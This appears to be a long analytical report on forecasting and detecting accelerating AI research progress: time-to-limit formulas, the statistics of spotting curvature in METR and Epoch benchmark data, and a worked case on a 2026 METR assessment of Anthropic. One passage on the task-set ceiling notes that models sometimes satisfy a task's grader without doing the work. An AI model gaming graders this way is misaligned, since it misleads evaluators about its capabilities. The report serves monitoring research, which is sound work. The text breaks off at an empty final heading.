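After n doublings, the next one takes Dqⁿ months and the later ones shrink in proportion, so the time left is Tqⁿ. The pace at that point is 1/qⁿ times the pace at onset, which is the speed-up, s. Therefore

time left to the limit = T ÷ s

A fifth of the time is gone when s is 1.25, half when the pace has doubled (s = 2), and three-quarters when s is 4. These fractions are the same whether q is 0.5 or 0.95, which is convenient because q is hard to estimate and forecasters disagree about it.

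The formula can also be written without T. If t months have passed since onset, the time left is t ÷ (s − 1). For example, if progress began to accelerate eight months ago and is now twice as fast, the limit is another eight months away. This form doesn't require q or D, but it requires the date of onset and is very sensitive to errors in s when s is close to 1. If the measured speed-up is 1.1, the estimated time left is 10 times the time elapsed. If the true speed-up is 1.05, the time left is 20 times the time elapsed, and if it is 1.15, less than 7 times. The estimate becomes more reliable as s rises, but there is then less time left to use it.

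An observer who doesn't know the date of onset can instead calculate the time left from the current doubling time. At the start of a doubling, the time left is the length of that doubling divided by 1 − q. That is twice the length if q is 0.5 and ten times if q is 0.9, so this estimate depends heavily on q.

All three versions depend on the current pace, but measurements describe the recent past. An evaluator who calculates s from the last completed doubling will overestimate the time left by a factor of 1/q, or by about 30% if q is 0.76.

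### The seventeen-month calculation

Chan and colleagues measure time from the point when AI research becomes fully automated. With the earlier averages for λ (1.40) and β (1.01), the growth rate rises with software quality to the power 0.39, so q is about 0.76. They set the first doubling time at 4.5 months, an estimate of how long software improvements alone now take to double the efficiency of AI training. Lifland and Jurkovic also used 4.5 months, but as the doubling time for time horizons.

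For the pace to rise tenfold, software quality has to double log₂(10) ÷ 0.39, or about 8.5, times. Chan and colleagues round this up to nine doublings and add them:

4.5 × (1 − 0.76⁹) ÷ (1 − 0.76) ≈ 17 months

The formulas for T and T/s give the same answer more directly. With the unrounded q of 0.763, T is 4.5 ÷ 0.237, or 19.0 months. When the pace is ten times as fast, a tenth of T is left, so progress reaches that pace after 0.9 × 19.0, or 17.1 months.

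The starting figure of 4.5 months could be either the length of the first doubling or the doubling time at onset. Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Singularity Has a Distribution* that if growth accelerates smoothly from a doubling time of 4.5 months at onset, the first doubling takes 3.9 months, because progress speeds up during it. The limit then comes after 16.65 months, and the tenfold pace after 15.0. This second reading seems closer to the evidence, since the 4.5 months is an estimate of today's pace, before full automation. T/s holds exactly on both readings.

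The next table applies the formulas to three values of q, each with a first doubling that takes 4.5 months. These are new calculations, not published forecasts. The time between the pace doubling and reaching tenfold is T/2 − T/10, or 0.4T.

| q | Limit, T (months) | Pace doubled (month) | Software quality by then | Pace ten times as fast (month) | From doubled to tenfold pace (months) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
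| 0.5 | 9.0 | 4.5 | 2× | 8.1 | 3.6 |
| 0.76 | 19.0 | 9.5 | 6× | 17.1 | 7.6 |
| 0.9 | 45.0 | 22.5 | 96× | 40.5 | 18.0 |

If the critical level is a tenfold pace, someone who learns of the acceleration just as the pace doubles has between 3.6 and 18 months left, depending on q. By then, five-ninths of the time between onset and the critical level has passed, whatever q is. Monitoring may detect the acceleration before or after the pace doubles, depending on how soon the curve becomes visible in the data.

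If the critical level is a capability rather than a pace, the share of time lost depends on q. Suppose the critical level is 32 times the starting capability. At a q of 0.76, capability reaches that level in month 14.1, 4.6 months after the pace has doubled. At a q of 0.9, capability reaches it in month 18.4, four months before the pace has doubled. A government that waited for the pace to double would act in time in the faster case if it could respond within 4.6 months, but it would act too late in the slower case however quickly it responded. A doubled pace is therefore a reasonable trigger only if the danger comes from the pace itself.

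### How uncertain the date is

A single figure such as 19 months leaves out two kinds of uncertainty. The first is the randomness of research, which Li and colleagues model as improvements that arrive at random times, and more often as the software gets better. They keep the growth rate at onset and the 0.39 exponent fixed, and vary only the size of each improvement.

If every improvement adds 1% to software quality, there is a 90% probability that the limit comes after 15.5 to 17.9 months. If every improvement doubles software quality, the average time to the limit is 19.0 months, the same as in the simple sum, but the 90% range is 9.7 to 31.9 months. This range is wider because a few large improvements can all arrive early or late, while variations in the timing of many small ones average out. Nobody has measured the size of a typical improvement, so it is unclear which range to use.

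The range doesn't narrow relative to the time left as the limit approaches. In the version with large improvements, the time left at any moment averages 4.22 times the current expected doubling time, with a 90% range of 2.1 to 7.1 times. Li and colleagues calculate that someone who needs 12 months and wants a 95% chance of finishing before the limit would have to begin while the doubling time is at least 5.6 months. The calibration starts with a doubling time of 4.5 months, so that person would have to begin before onset. With 1% improvements, 12 months from onset would almost always be enough.

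Uncertainty about q matters more. As q approaches 1, D ÷ (1 − q) grows without bound, so even a small chance that q is barely below 1 can dominate the average. Li and colleagues illustrate this with a spread of values for r that matches one of Ho and Whitfill's published intervals. Among the values of r above 1, the median time to the limit is 17.3 months, but 15% of the probability lies beyond five years and 7% beyond ten. The average T is infinite, so a forecaster should report a median and a range instead.

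### The error of the exponential forecaster

Ten doublings make capability 1,024 times as great. A forecaster who assumes that each doubling takes 4.5 months will expect the tenth to finish in month 45. It finishes in month 17.7 if q is 0.76, about 27 months earlier than forecast, and in month 29.3 if q is 0.9, about 16 months earlier.

Few forecasters would ignore new data for that long. The next table, also a new calculation, shows the results if the forecaster instead assumes after each doubling that every remaining one will take as long as the latest. The last two columns give the time left when five of the ten doublings are complete.

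| q | Tenth doubling, actual (month) | Forecast from the old trend | Forecast refitted after two doublings | Forecast refitted after five doublings | Time left after five, forecast (months) | Time left after five, actual (months) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 9.0 | 45 | 24.8 | 10.1 | 1.4 | 0.3 |
| 0.76 | 17.7 | 45 | 35.4 | 21.7 | 7.6 | 3.6 |
| 0.9 | 29.3 | 45 | 41.0 | 33.2 | 14.8 | 10.9 |

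Refitting removes most of the error in the date. At a q of 0.76, the forecast is 27 months late at the start and 4 months late after five doublings, a reduction of about 85%. A forecaster who updated only the level of capability after five doublings, and kept the old doubling time, would remove less than a third of the error, because they would still expect the tenth doubling in month 36.6.

The error in the time left is much more persistent. After five doublings at a q of 0.76, the refitted forecast puts the time left at 7.6 months, more than twice the actual 3.6. An official who needs six months to respond would wrongly think there was enough time. The ratio of forecast to actual time is larger for more distant targets, because the forecaster ignores that each remaining doubling will be shorter than the one before.

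Real forecasts would probably be worse than the table shows. Capability measurements are noisy, so forecasters usually fit a trend to several doublings at once, which biases the estimate towards the older, slower pace. In the same case, averaging the last three doubling times raises the estimate of the time left from 7.6 to 10.2 months.

Estimating q from the last two doublings and applying the formula gives exactly the right answer if the data are perfect. But if one measured length is 10% too long and the other 10% too short, the estimate of q could be as low as 0.62 or as high as 0.93 when the true value is 0.76. The estimated time to the limit would then be between 2.7 and 15 times the length of the next doubling, when it should be 4.2 times. Extrapolating the curve is right on average only if the data are very good, while refitting to recent doublings reliably gives an answer that is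 too late.

### When there is no limit

T/s is a property of curves with a constant q, and a good fit to past data doesn't guarantee that growth will keep following the curve. Li and colleagues recall that in 1960 von Foerster, Mora and Amiot fitted a curve of this kind to two thousand years of world population, and the curve reached infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026. Population growth began to slow within about a decade of the 1960 paper.

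In Ord's example of growth without a limit, the monthly growth rate starts at 10% and rises by ten points a month. It doubles after one month and reaches 100%, ten times its starting value, eight months after that. T/s would put the tenfold growth rate only 0.8 months after the doubling, which underestimates the time by a factor of ten. It would also put a limit one month after the doubling, although this growth has none. Capability still grows as e^(0.05t²), reaching about 150 times its original level after ten months.

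A fixed delay in the feedback loop removes the limit, as a minimum generation time does. In one of Li and colleagues' models, an improvement adds to research capacity only after a fixed deployment delay. With a three-month delay and Chan and colleagues' parameters, the logarithm of capability and the pace of progress both eventually double about every 6.4 months. A fivefold rise in pace then takes about 15 months however fast progress already is, whereas under T/s each fivefold rise takes a fifth as long as the one before.

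Delays of this length are realistic. In the seventeen-month calculation, a tenfold pace means software quality doubles every two weeks. If a new generation of AI systems still took three months to train, each would have to be about 100 times as good as its predecessor to sustain that pace. The pace can therefore reach tenfold only if generations become much shorter or the jumps between them become huge.

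The acceleration can also fade. Cunningham and colleagues point out that the strength of the feedback can change as progress continues, so an acceleration that sustains itself for a while may prove temporary. This is why Tadepalli counts growth as an intelligence explosion only if the growth rate keeps rising in proportion as the technology improves. The simplest acceleration that ends is a one-off step. Ord gives the example of AI making all research ten times as fast without changing the shape of the curve, which would produce a decade of progress every year. Using T/s, one would wrongly conclude that 90% of the time to a limit was gone, when no limit exists.

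The feedback may not yet be strong enough for T/s to apply. Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate how much more productive AI research becomes when AI capability rises by one point on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Self-sustaining acceleration needs a gain of at least 15%, and they put the gain since the launch of coding agents at about 9%. They describe the data and the model as highly uncertain, but they think the figure has been rising.

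Strengthening feedback creates an error in the other direction because it lowers q. Suppose the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the second takes 90% as long as the first, the third 80% as long as the second, and so on until the ratio reaches 50% and stays there. When the fourth doubling begins, almost 12 months have passed and the pace has roughly doubled. T/s gives another 12 months, but the limit is only 5 months away, so T/s is not a safe minimum.

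### What survives a change of model

The last table, also a new calculation, compares four continuations of the same history. In that history, the doubling time is 5.1 months at onset and halves over the next 9.5 months, as in the smooth acceleration case with q = 0.76. All times and capability levels are relative to the moment when the pace has doubled.

| What happens after the pace has doubled | Months until the pace is ten times that at onset | Months until capability is 32× | Months until capability is 1,024× |
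|---|---|---|---|
| Doublings keep shortening, q = 0.76 | 7.6 | 7.0 | 8.9 |
| The pace doubles again every 9.5 months | 22 | 9.1 | 14.5 |
| The pace rises by the same amount each month | 76 | 10.1 | 17.6 |
| The pace stays at twice the old one | never | 12.8 | 25.7 |

The time left until a tenfold pace depends almost entirely on the growth model. Someone who has seen the pace only double can't tell whether a tenfold pace is eight months away, six years away or never coming. The claim that half the time has passed holds only if q is constant.

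Estimates for nearby capability levels depend much less on which continuation is assumed. Capability grows 32-fold in 7 to 13 months under all four continuations, compared with almost 26 months at the old doubling time. Extrapolating the old trend therefore gives a date at least a year too late, even if the acceleration has already ended. For 1,024-fold growth, the range widens to 9–26 months.

As long as progress doesn't slow down, the time to reach a given capability at the current pace is also a maximum in all four cases. A planner concerned about the 32× level can therefore treat 12.8 months as the longest time available without deciding which curve is right. No minimum is as dependable, because a falling q could make the date earlier than any row of the table shows.

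## Estimating how soon the curvature shows in the data

All of these estimates start from the day someone knows that progress has accelerated. But evaluators have to infer this from a few noisy scores, so they have to wait until the bend in the trend is larger than the scatter around it. A standard statistical formula gives the length of this wait, which is discouragingly long for data like METR's.

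### A test for curvature

Suppose an evaluator plots the time horizon of each new frontier model against its release date, and counts the horizon in doublings so that exponential growth is a straight line. To test for acceleration, the evaluator fits a parabola:

doublings = a + b × t + c × t²

Here t is time in years and c is the curvature, which is 0 if growth is exponential. If c is positive, the pace rises by 2c doublings per year every year.

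Scores scatter around any curve, so the fitted c will differ from the true one by chance. The standard error is the typical size of that difference. For n models spread evenly over W years, it is about

standard error of c = 13.4 × scatter ÷ (√n × W²)

where the scatter is the standard deviation of the scores around the curve. The 13.4 is the square root of 180. It comes from the part of t² that a straight line can't imitate, which has a variance of W⁴/180. A common rule is to accept the curvature as real once the fitted c is two standard errors above zero, which scatter alone would produce about 2% of the time.

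With a scatter of half a doubling and 12 models over 18 months, the standard error of c is 13.4 × 0.5 ÷ (3.46 × 2.25), or 0.86. To show in the data, c has to reach about two standard errors, or 1.7. A doubling time of 4.5 months at the start is a pace of 2.7 doublings a year, and a c of 1.7 would raise that to 7.8 after 18 months, almost three times as fast. If the pace only doubled over the 18 months, c would be about 0.9, or roughly one standard error, which could easily be chance.

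A realistic scatter for the measured time horizons is a standard deviation of about half a doubling. METR (2026) puts the historical error bars at about a factor of 2 in each direction, which is about two standard deviations for a 95% interval. Comparisons between models are a bit more precise, because some of the error is common to all the models and moves the whole curve up or down without bending it.

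Because of the W² in the formula, a longer window reduces the standard error far more than extra models do. If models keep coming out at the same rate, doubling the window cuts the standard error by a factor of 5.7, while doubling the number of models in the same window cuts it by a factor of 1.4. For the same reason, halving the scatter or testing four times as many models shortens the wait to detect a constant curvature by only about a quarter.

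A change in slope is much easier to detect than curvature. The standard error of a slope is 3.5 × scatter ÷ (√n × W), which is a third of a doubling per year in the same example. If the evaluator already knows the old trend exactly, a sudden doubling of the pace reaches two standard errors after about 7 months, and a 40% increase does so after about 13. Evaluators will therefore usually know that progress is faster well before they know whether it is still speeding up.

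### Early alarms and false ones

An evaluator who wants earlier warning can accept weaker evidence. If the curvature is constant, requiring its estimate to exceed zero by one standard error instead of two shortens the wait for detection by about a quarter, but scatter alone then triggers the alarm 16% of the time instead of 2%.

Those percentages are for a single test, but monitors test again whenever a new model comes out. A simpler alarm would sound when any one model scores at least a full doubling above the old trend. With a scatter of half a doubling, each model has a 2.3% chance of setting it off by chance, and the probability of at least one false alarm over 12 models is 24%. If the threshold is lowered to half a doubling, that probability rises to 87%.

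Requiring two models in a row above the full doubling reduces the 24% to less than 1%. At eight models a year, this delays detection by about six weeks. But the calculation assumes that the errors of successive models are independent. METR tests all models on the same tasks, so if a new model is unusually good at those particular tasks, its successor probably will be too.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain et al., 2025) tests an acceleration detector on simulated data. In the simulations, AI capabilities suddenly begin to improve 2, 4 or 8 times as fast. The detector receives only benchmark scores, from which it estimates capabilities. It then fits two straight lines that meet at a breakpoint to these estimates, and reports an acceleration if the second line is sufficiently steeper than the first.

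With moderate noise, the detector found a doubled pace within two to three months. Larger accelerations took almost as long to detect. Noise had the largest effect on detection time, and raising it from half the baseline level to four times that level made detection take 4.1 times as long on average. When the simulated pace didn't change, the detector falsely reported an acceleration 38% of the time on average, and between 14% and 54% depending on the noise and the length of the observation period.

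A false-positive rate of 38% makes an alarm hard to interpret. Suppose there is a 10% chance that progress accelerates during some period, and the detector never misses an acceleration. An alarm would then be correct only 23% of the time. If the prior chance is 50%, the figure is 72%. Ho, Denain and colleagues suggest using the detector to flag possible accelerations for further investigation, which seems right, since an alarm like this would hardly be enough to justify a law.

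Acceleration is also easier to detect in the simulations than in real data. One example in the appendix has 600 models over ten years, with noise equal to one to two months of progress. METR's noise of half a doubling equals more than two months of progress at a 4.5-month doubling time, and its January 2026 update re-estimated only 14 models. The simulated pace also changes on a single day, while Epoch AI acknowledges that real accelerations may be more continuous and may need other methods.

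### The time left when the alarm sounds

Suppose that the alarm sounds when capability stands one doubling above the old trend, and that the evaluator knows the old trend exactly. On a smooth curve with a constant q, capability has doubled ln(1 − x) ÷ ln q times once a share x of the time to the limit has passed. The old trend, taken as the growth rate at onset, would have given x ÷ |ln q| doublings. The lead is the difference:

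lead in doublings = (−ln(1 − x) − x) ÷ |ln q|

Setting the lead to 1 and solving for x gives the date of the alarm. The next table gives this date for the three values of q used earlier, each with a first doubling of 4.5 months. The figures are new calculations, and the critical level is again ten times the pace at onset.

| q | Alarm (months after onset) | Pace at the alarm, relative to onset | Months from alarm to tenfold pace | Months left after a three-month reporting delay |
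|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 6.9 | 4.3× | 1.2 | −1.8 |
| 0.76 | 10.8 | 2.3× | 6.3 | 3.3 |
| 0.9 | 17.6 | 1.6× | 22.9 | 19.9 |

When q is 0.9, the alarm comes late but still leaves almost two years before the pace reaches tenfold. When q is 0.5, the alarm comes after only seven months, but 85% of the time to the tenfold pace has already passed. Decision-makers hear of the acceleration three months after the alarm, which is almost two months after the pace reaches tenfold. That delay takes up 13% of the remaining time in the slow case (q = 0.9) and about half of it in the middle case.

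In the middle case, a more sensitive alarm that sounds at half a doubling comes 8.2 months after onset and leaves 8.9 months of warning instead of 6.3. But it has an 87% chance of at least one false alarm over 12 models, so officials might have learnt to ignore it before it sounds correctly.

The table is optimistic because it leaves out scatter and assumes the old trend is known. An evaluator who has only the models released since onset must use the curvature test instead. With eight models a year and a scatter of half a doubling, the test's expected result reaches two standard errors about 26 months after onset when q is 0.9, which leaves 15 months before the pace reaches tenfold. When q is 0.76, it takes about 15 months and leaves less than 2. When q is 0.5, the pace reaches tenfold first, when only five models have come out.

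Those are the dates when the average result passes the threshold, so about half the time the evaluator would need longer. In the middle case, the curvature reaches one standard error after 13 months, with about 4 months left. Waiting until it reaches two standard errors would use up more than half of those 4 months.

All the alarm dates scale in proportion to the length of the first doubling. If the first doubling takes nine months instead of 4.5, the alarm at a q of 0.76 leaves 12.5 months. At a q of 0.5, it leaves 2.4 months, which is still less than the reporting delay.

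### How long the 2024 acceleration took to find

AI progress sped up in 2024 on both METR's measure and Epoch's, so we can check how long detection took in practice. METR noticed a possible change in March 2025, in its first paper on time horizons. According to AI Futures Project, METR found that OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet were above the long-run trend but called the gap "difficult to distinguish from noise". The gap remained under other methods, such as giving models partial credit.

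METR's figures were much clearer ten months later. Time Horizon 1.1 (METR, 2026) gave a doubling time of 89 days since the start of 2024, compared with 196 days since 2019. That makes recent progress about 2.2 times as fast as the long-run trend. METR published an interval of 107 to 161 days for the trend since 2023, but none for the steeper trend since 2024.

Part of the change came from METR expanding its task set from 170 to 228 and revising many of the old tasks. The old set gave a doubling time of 109 days for the period since 2024, so the update made progress look about 23% faster, though the two sets of tested models also differed slightly. The estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%. A monitor trying to catch an acceleration early would be looking for a speed-up of about this size, but much of this one came from revising the test.

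Epoch's index shows a similar delay. In November 2025, Ho, Denain and colleagues ran their detector on the real data and found a breakpoint in April 2024, 19 months earlier. The slope after it was 1.95 times the slope before, just below their twofold threshold, so their rule would not have flagged the clearest acceleration in the data.

The same discovery would take less than 19 months today, because the index was not available in its current form in 2024. One of its two reference models, GPT-5, only came out in August 2025. Still, 19 months is much longer than the two to three months in the simulations.

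Even in hindsight, the two measures differ on when progress accelerated and by how much. Epoch AI estimates that growth in its index accelerated by 90% in April 2024, from about 8 points a year to about 15, while growth in METR's time horizons accelerated by 40% in October 2024. Epoch AI also warns that scores from before 2023 are highly uncertain, and any error in the old pace changes the estimated acceleration. If the old pace was 10 points a year, for example, the acceleration was 50%.

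In April 2026, Epoch AI published a more careful test on four measures of capability. It fitted each candidate curve to the earlier data and checked how well the curve predicted the capability of models released over the following months. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration. The best description was a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models (which work through a problem at length before answering) and one for the rest. Reasoning models made a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as other models.

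The fourth measure, based on the coding benchmark WeirdML V2, showed no acceleration. The benchmark allows a model only five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that recent training has not focused on. There was also only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so the analysis could have missed a real change. The other three measures concentrate on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers automatically. It is therefore unclear how far the acceleration extends to other work.

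None of this showed whether the doublings were still getting shorter. On individual measures, several faster-growing curves also predicted well, so Epoch could not determine the growth rate. Moss (2026), in *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, found that four shapes fitted METR's data equally well, including an exponential, a superexponential and a curve that levels off, but their forecasts differed widely. The 95% interval for when the time horizon reaches 125 years ran from June 2031 to October 2033 on the exponential, and from July 2028 to March 2032 on one of the superexponentials.

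Later data from Epoch's index suggest that the change in 2024 was a one-off step. According to Epoch AI, the best score has risen in a straight line since September 2024, at 14 points a year. On this measure, a forecaster who took the change as the start of steadily shortening doublings would have raised a false alarm. They would still have been right to abandon the old trend, which would have produced badly wrong forecasts.

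The same data can also wrongly suggest that growth is slowing. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) fits an S-shaped curve to METR's 15 leading models up to November 2025 and finds that growth began to slow on 6 June 2025. The S-curve has a mean squared error of 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential. However, the paper measures error on the time horizon itself rather than its logarithm, so the few models with the longest horizons dominate the result.

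Such a curve levels off at twice its height at the turning point. The leading models of mid-2025 had horizons of about 1.5 to 2.5 hours, which implies a ceiling of roughly 3 to 5 hours. The preprint is dated 9 February 2026. That same month, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, whose horizon METR estimated at about 12 hours on a slightly different set of tasks. The curve turned out to be as fragile as the exponential forecasts Ge and colleagues had used it to question, though they had said they weren't offering a forecast of their own.

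### The ceiling of the task set

METR can estimate a model's horizon only if it has tasks that the model fails. Ord notes that METR itself says it can't estimate horizons beyond 16 hours with the version of its task set used for the published chart. Globaia puts the top of that chart at roughly 17 hours in April 2026. The measure therefore became unreliable just as AI systems were starting to do more of AI research.

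Planned Obsolescence, a blog whose author works at METR, describes the problem of measuring Opus 4.6. The data included 19 software tasks that would take a person more than eight hours, and the model solved 14 of them at least some of the time. The resulting interval for its horizon, 5.3 to 66 hours, corresponds to a scatter of about 0.9 doublings. If every model in the earlier example had that much scatter, the pace would have to more than quadruple within 18 months to pass the curvature test.

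In mid-January 2026, the author predicted that the best time horizon would be about 24 hours by the end of the year, with an 80% chance that it would be under 40. That was already above the long-run trend. A few weeks later, after Opus 4.6, the author expected more than 100 hours on such tasks, if anyone could still measure it. The author had unusually good access to the data, but still raised the year-end estimate by two doublings because of one model, and couldn't tell from the measurement how large the change should be.

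Adding longer tasks reduces the uncertainty, but it can also distort the trend. METR's January update raised the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31, and the upper bound for Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 times the central estimate to 2.3 times. But people had completed timed attempts at only 5 of the 31, and METR estimated the length of the others. If those estimates are all too high by the same factor, every model near the ceiling gets a horizon that is too long, and the curve bends upward at the top. New tasks can also leave a kink in the trend where the new set replaces the old one, as the change in the doubling time showed.

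Cheating causes a similar problem. A model can sometimes satisfy the program that grades a task without doing the work, and METR removed or revised some tasks because they made this too easy. An evaluator can count such runs as successes or as failures. If newer models cheat more often, this choice affects the newest points most and so changes the curvature. If a model's horizon is twice as long under one rule as under the other, the choice of rule alone can set off the alarm in the table, because it shifts the horizon by a full doubling.

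These errors are serious for someone trying to measure changes over a few months. A critique titled *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* accepts that the trend is visible over several years but argues that noise hides it over shorter periods. Its example is GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released 15 months apart. The later model was obviously more capable, yet METR's intervals don't clearly separate the two.

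### How the scale can create a bend

Even perfect measurements would not settle whether equal steps on the scale are equally hard. METR's method assumes that each doubling of the time a person needs for a task makes it harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's results for 26 AI systems on its 228 tasks and estimated the relationship from the data instead.

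The measured relationship between task length and difficulty for AI was close to a straight line overall but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, where longer tasks were hardly any harder. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. If AI improved at a steady rate, a monitor would see its time horizon accelerate through this range and then slow down, though neither change would reflect the pace of research.

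This doesn't explain away the growth on METR's chart, which Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute. METR's published horizons match Nguyen and Fithian's estimates of the systems' underlying ability almost perfectly, better than their own corrected horizons do. A straight line fits the whole set of tasks well enough that the errors in one range matter little. But nobody knows whether it will fit longer tasks. There may be another flat stretch beyond one day, and checks that assume a straight line wouldn't reveal it.

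There is some reason to expect superexponential growth. Planned Obsolescence points out that a one-hour debugging job is almost impossible to divide, while a project of several months is mostly a collection of smaller jobs. If AI systems can divide long projects in the same way, a system that reliably handles 80-hour tasks might be able to make progress on projects of any size. Its time horizon, which METR measures by how long one person would take alone, would then grow superexponentially even if research didn't speed up. Planned Obsolescence also describes a colleague's proposal to measure the time horizon by how long a large team would take. The two measures have been almost the same for tasks up to about 20 hours, so past data can't show how far they will diverge on longer ones.

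The Epoch Capabilities Index is a useful second measure, but it has its own scale problem. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, compares it to IQ, where the step from 115 to 130 need not be the same increase in ability as the step from 85 to 100, because the statistical model determines the size of the intervals. Lewis also argues that benchmarks are not independent of the models they test, and gives the acceleration of 2024 as an example. Agreement between Epoch's index and METR's horizons is therefore weaker evidence of acceleration than agreement between independent measures would be.

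Ord shows that taking a logarithm can remove superexponential growth but not a singularity. If capability grows as e^(0.05t²), it is superexponential, but its logarithm is 0.05t², which grows more slowly than any exponential. If a quantity instead reaches infinity at some date, so does its logarithm. Whether there is a singularity therefore depends less on the choice of scale than whether growth is superexponential, although data over a limited period can't settle on their own whether there is one.

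### A population curve that reached infinity

The population curve that von Foerster, Mora and Amiot published in 1960 was close to a hyperbola with a q of about 0.5. It reached infinity in November 2026, almost 67 years later, so population would have doubled in about 33 years, then again in 17, then in 8. By 2022 the curve would have passed 40 billion people, while the actual population was about 8 billion.

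The acceleration was real, and economists later found a plausible mechanism for it. Ord cites the economist Michael Kremer, who showed in 1993 that the growth rate of the human population had been roughly proportional to its size over most of the last million years. In Kremer's model, more people produced more technology, which supported more people. The models of AI research have much the same feedback.

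Someone monitoring population in 1960 would therefore have been right to report superexponential growth, but not to conclude that it would continue. Growth slowed because families began having fewer children, and past population totals gave almost no sign that this would happen. The likely limits on AI progress, such as a shortage of chips or a minimum time to train each new model, could be just as hard to see in a chart of capability scores until they take effect.

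## A worked case: the acceleration measured at Anthropic in 2026

Progress at Anthropic began to speed up only in October 2025, so there has been far less time to study the trend than the decades demographers had to find out where the population curve went wrong. The main source is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November 2026. Its figures are good enough to put into the formulas for the time left, though the answers range from a few months to no limit.

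### What METR saw and what it could publish

METR's staff worked on the study from 12 August to 29 October 2026. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people and included about fifteen interviews with Anthropic's employees. METR took no payment, but Anthropic let it use Anthropic's models for free, mostly to analyse data.

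The newsletter writer thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes METR's summary of the data Anthropic supplied. This data covers far more than any public chart. It includes benchmark scores for internal models, historical figures on the efficiency of Anthropic's algorithms, the computing power used for training in many areas, headcounts, lines of code, spending on AI agents, and surveys in which staff estimated how much AI helped them. Anthropic withheld a few items it considered too sensitive.

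METR wrote about 100 pages, and Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information before publication. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could only disclose this and state whether its findings depended on the missing material, and they did. The public version leaves out key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR concedes that readers have to rely on its judgment more than they should for a question this important.

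That judgment warrants some caution. METR acknowledges that it could lose future access to companies if it criticises redactions. One member of the team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides computing power between capabilities and safety, though this probably has little effect on the acceleration estimate.

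### An estimate of about two

The central measurement is the growth of Anthropic's capability index, the AECI, since October 2025. METR estimates that the index has risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* quotes METR as saying that the past year brought as much benchmark progress as the two years from October 2023 to October 2025.

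The interval understates the uncertainty, because METR's estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 when it made other choices in the analysis. Including models from all developers, for example, lowered the figure to 1.4. Bot Mutiny gives METR's two explanations for the gap. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, which would make 1.9 too high. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do, which would be some reason to prefer the figure based on Anthropic's models alone.

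METR's overall judgment also draws on the evidence it couldn't publish. Most of the staff on the project think Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though they wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. Their conclusion is more believable because they had thought a large acceleration unlikely, since research has diminishing returns and depends on growing computing power.

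METR attributes most of the current acceleration to AI, perhaps about 80%, but calls this estimate substantially uncertain. If the pace has doubled, that share means AI's help alone would have made progress about 1.8 times as fast. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, but it thinks causes other than AI probably played a large role in late 2025, when the acceleration began.

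The AI systems mostly work as assistants and can't yet make highly significant contributions on their own to the most important parts of training a model, although researchers described early signs that this could change soon. In informal polls, staff with access to the best internal model reported being about 12 times as productive on average as they would be without AI. According to The Indian Express, that is double what staff had reported a few months earlier, when they were using Claude Mythos 5. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR considers these polls very weak evidence, because people answered with little effort and a faster employee doesn't make the whole company faster by the same factor. Even if the twelvefold gain is real, most of it would be lost before the finished model if the company as a whole moves only twice as fast.

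METR gives several reasons why it might be overestimating the acceleration. The AECI covers tasks whose results are easy to check, and progress may be slower on other work. The baseline may also have been unusually slow. If Anthropic's normal pace was a quarter higher than in the baseline years, the estimate falls from 1.9 to 1.5. But the AECI has sometimes risen more slowly than AI's real-world effects, and further automation could speed up progress again.

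### What the unreleased models added

Much of the evidence for an acceleration comes from models that the public has never used. Anthropic's figures from earlier in 2026 show why the evidence from public models was ambiguous. When it released Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic fitted a straight line through its best models up to Claude Opus 4.6 and found a slope of about 13.6 AECI points a year. Claude Mythos Preview, the first of a new family above Opus, scored 5.8 points above that line, which put it about five months ahead of the trend. Opus 4.7 scored only 1.0 point above the line, less than a month ahead.

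Anyone who saw only those two models could reasonably have concluded that Anthropic had made a single jump by moving to a new kind of model, and that research had not sped up. thezvi always doubted this explanation but accepts that it was consistent with the public data.

METR could add three newer models, which it calls Model 2 (Anthropic finished training it in July), Model 3 (August to September) and Model 4 (September to October). Their scores are too high to fit a single jump followed by a return to the old slope. In October, Anthropic had put the speed-up at about 1.7 in the system card for Claude Haiku 5.5 (the document on capabilities and safety that accompanies a new model). Infobae reports that METR's figure of 1.9 is higher because it includes the newer unreleased models.

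The extra models don't rule out a jump altogether. In *dprkay's Shortform*, forum user dprkay (2026) replotted METR's graph and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one also fits quite well. dprkay expects that Mythos was a large step up and that using it inside the company then sped up research moderately.

dprkay also noticed that Model 2 and an early version of Model 3 have the same dates as two public models, and inferred that each is another version of a model already on the chart. If so, METR has fewer independent observations than the number of points suggests. Model 4 may belong to the Mythos family, which would make it a poor comparison with the Opus models before it. With so few models, one or two such details can shift the slope considerably.

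### From onset to publication

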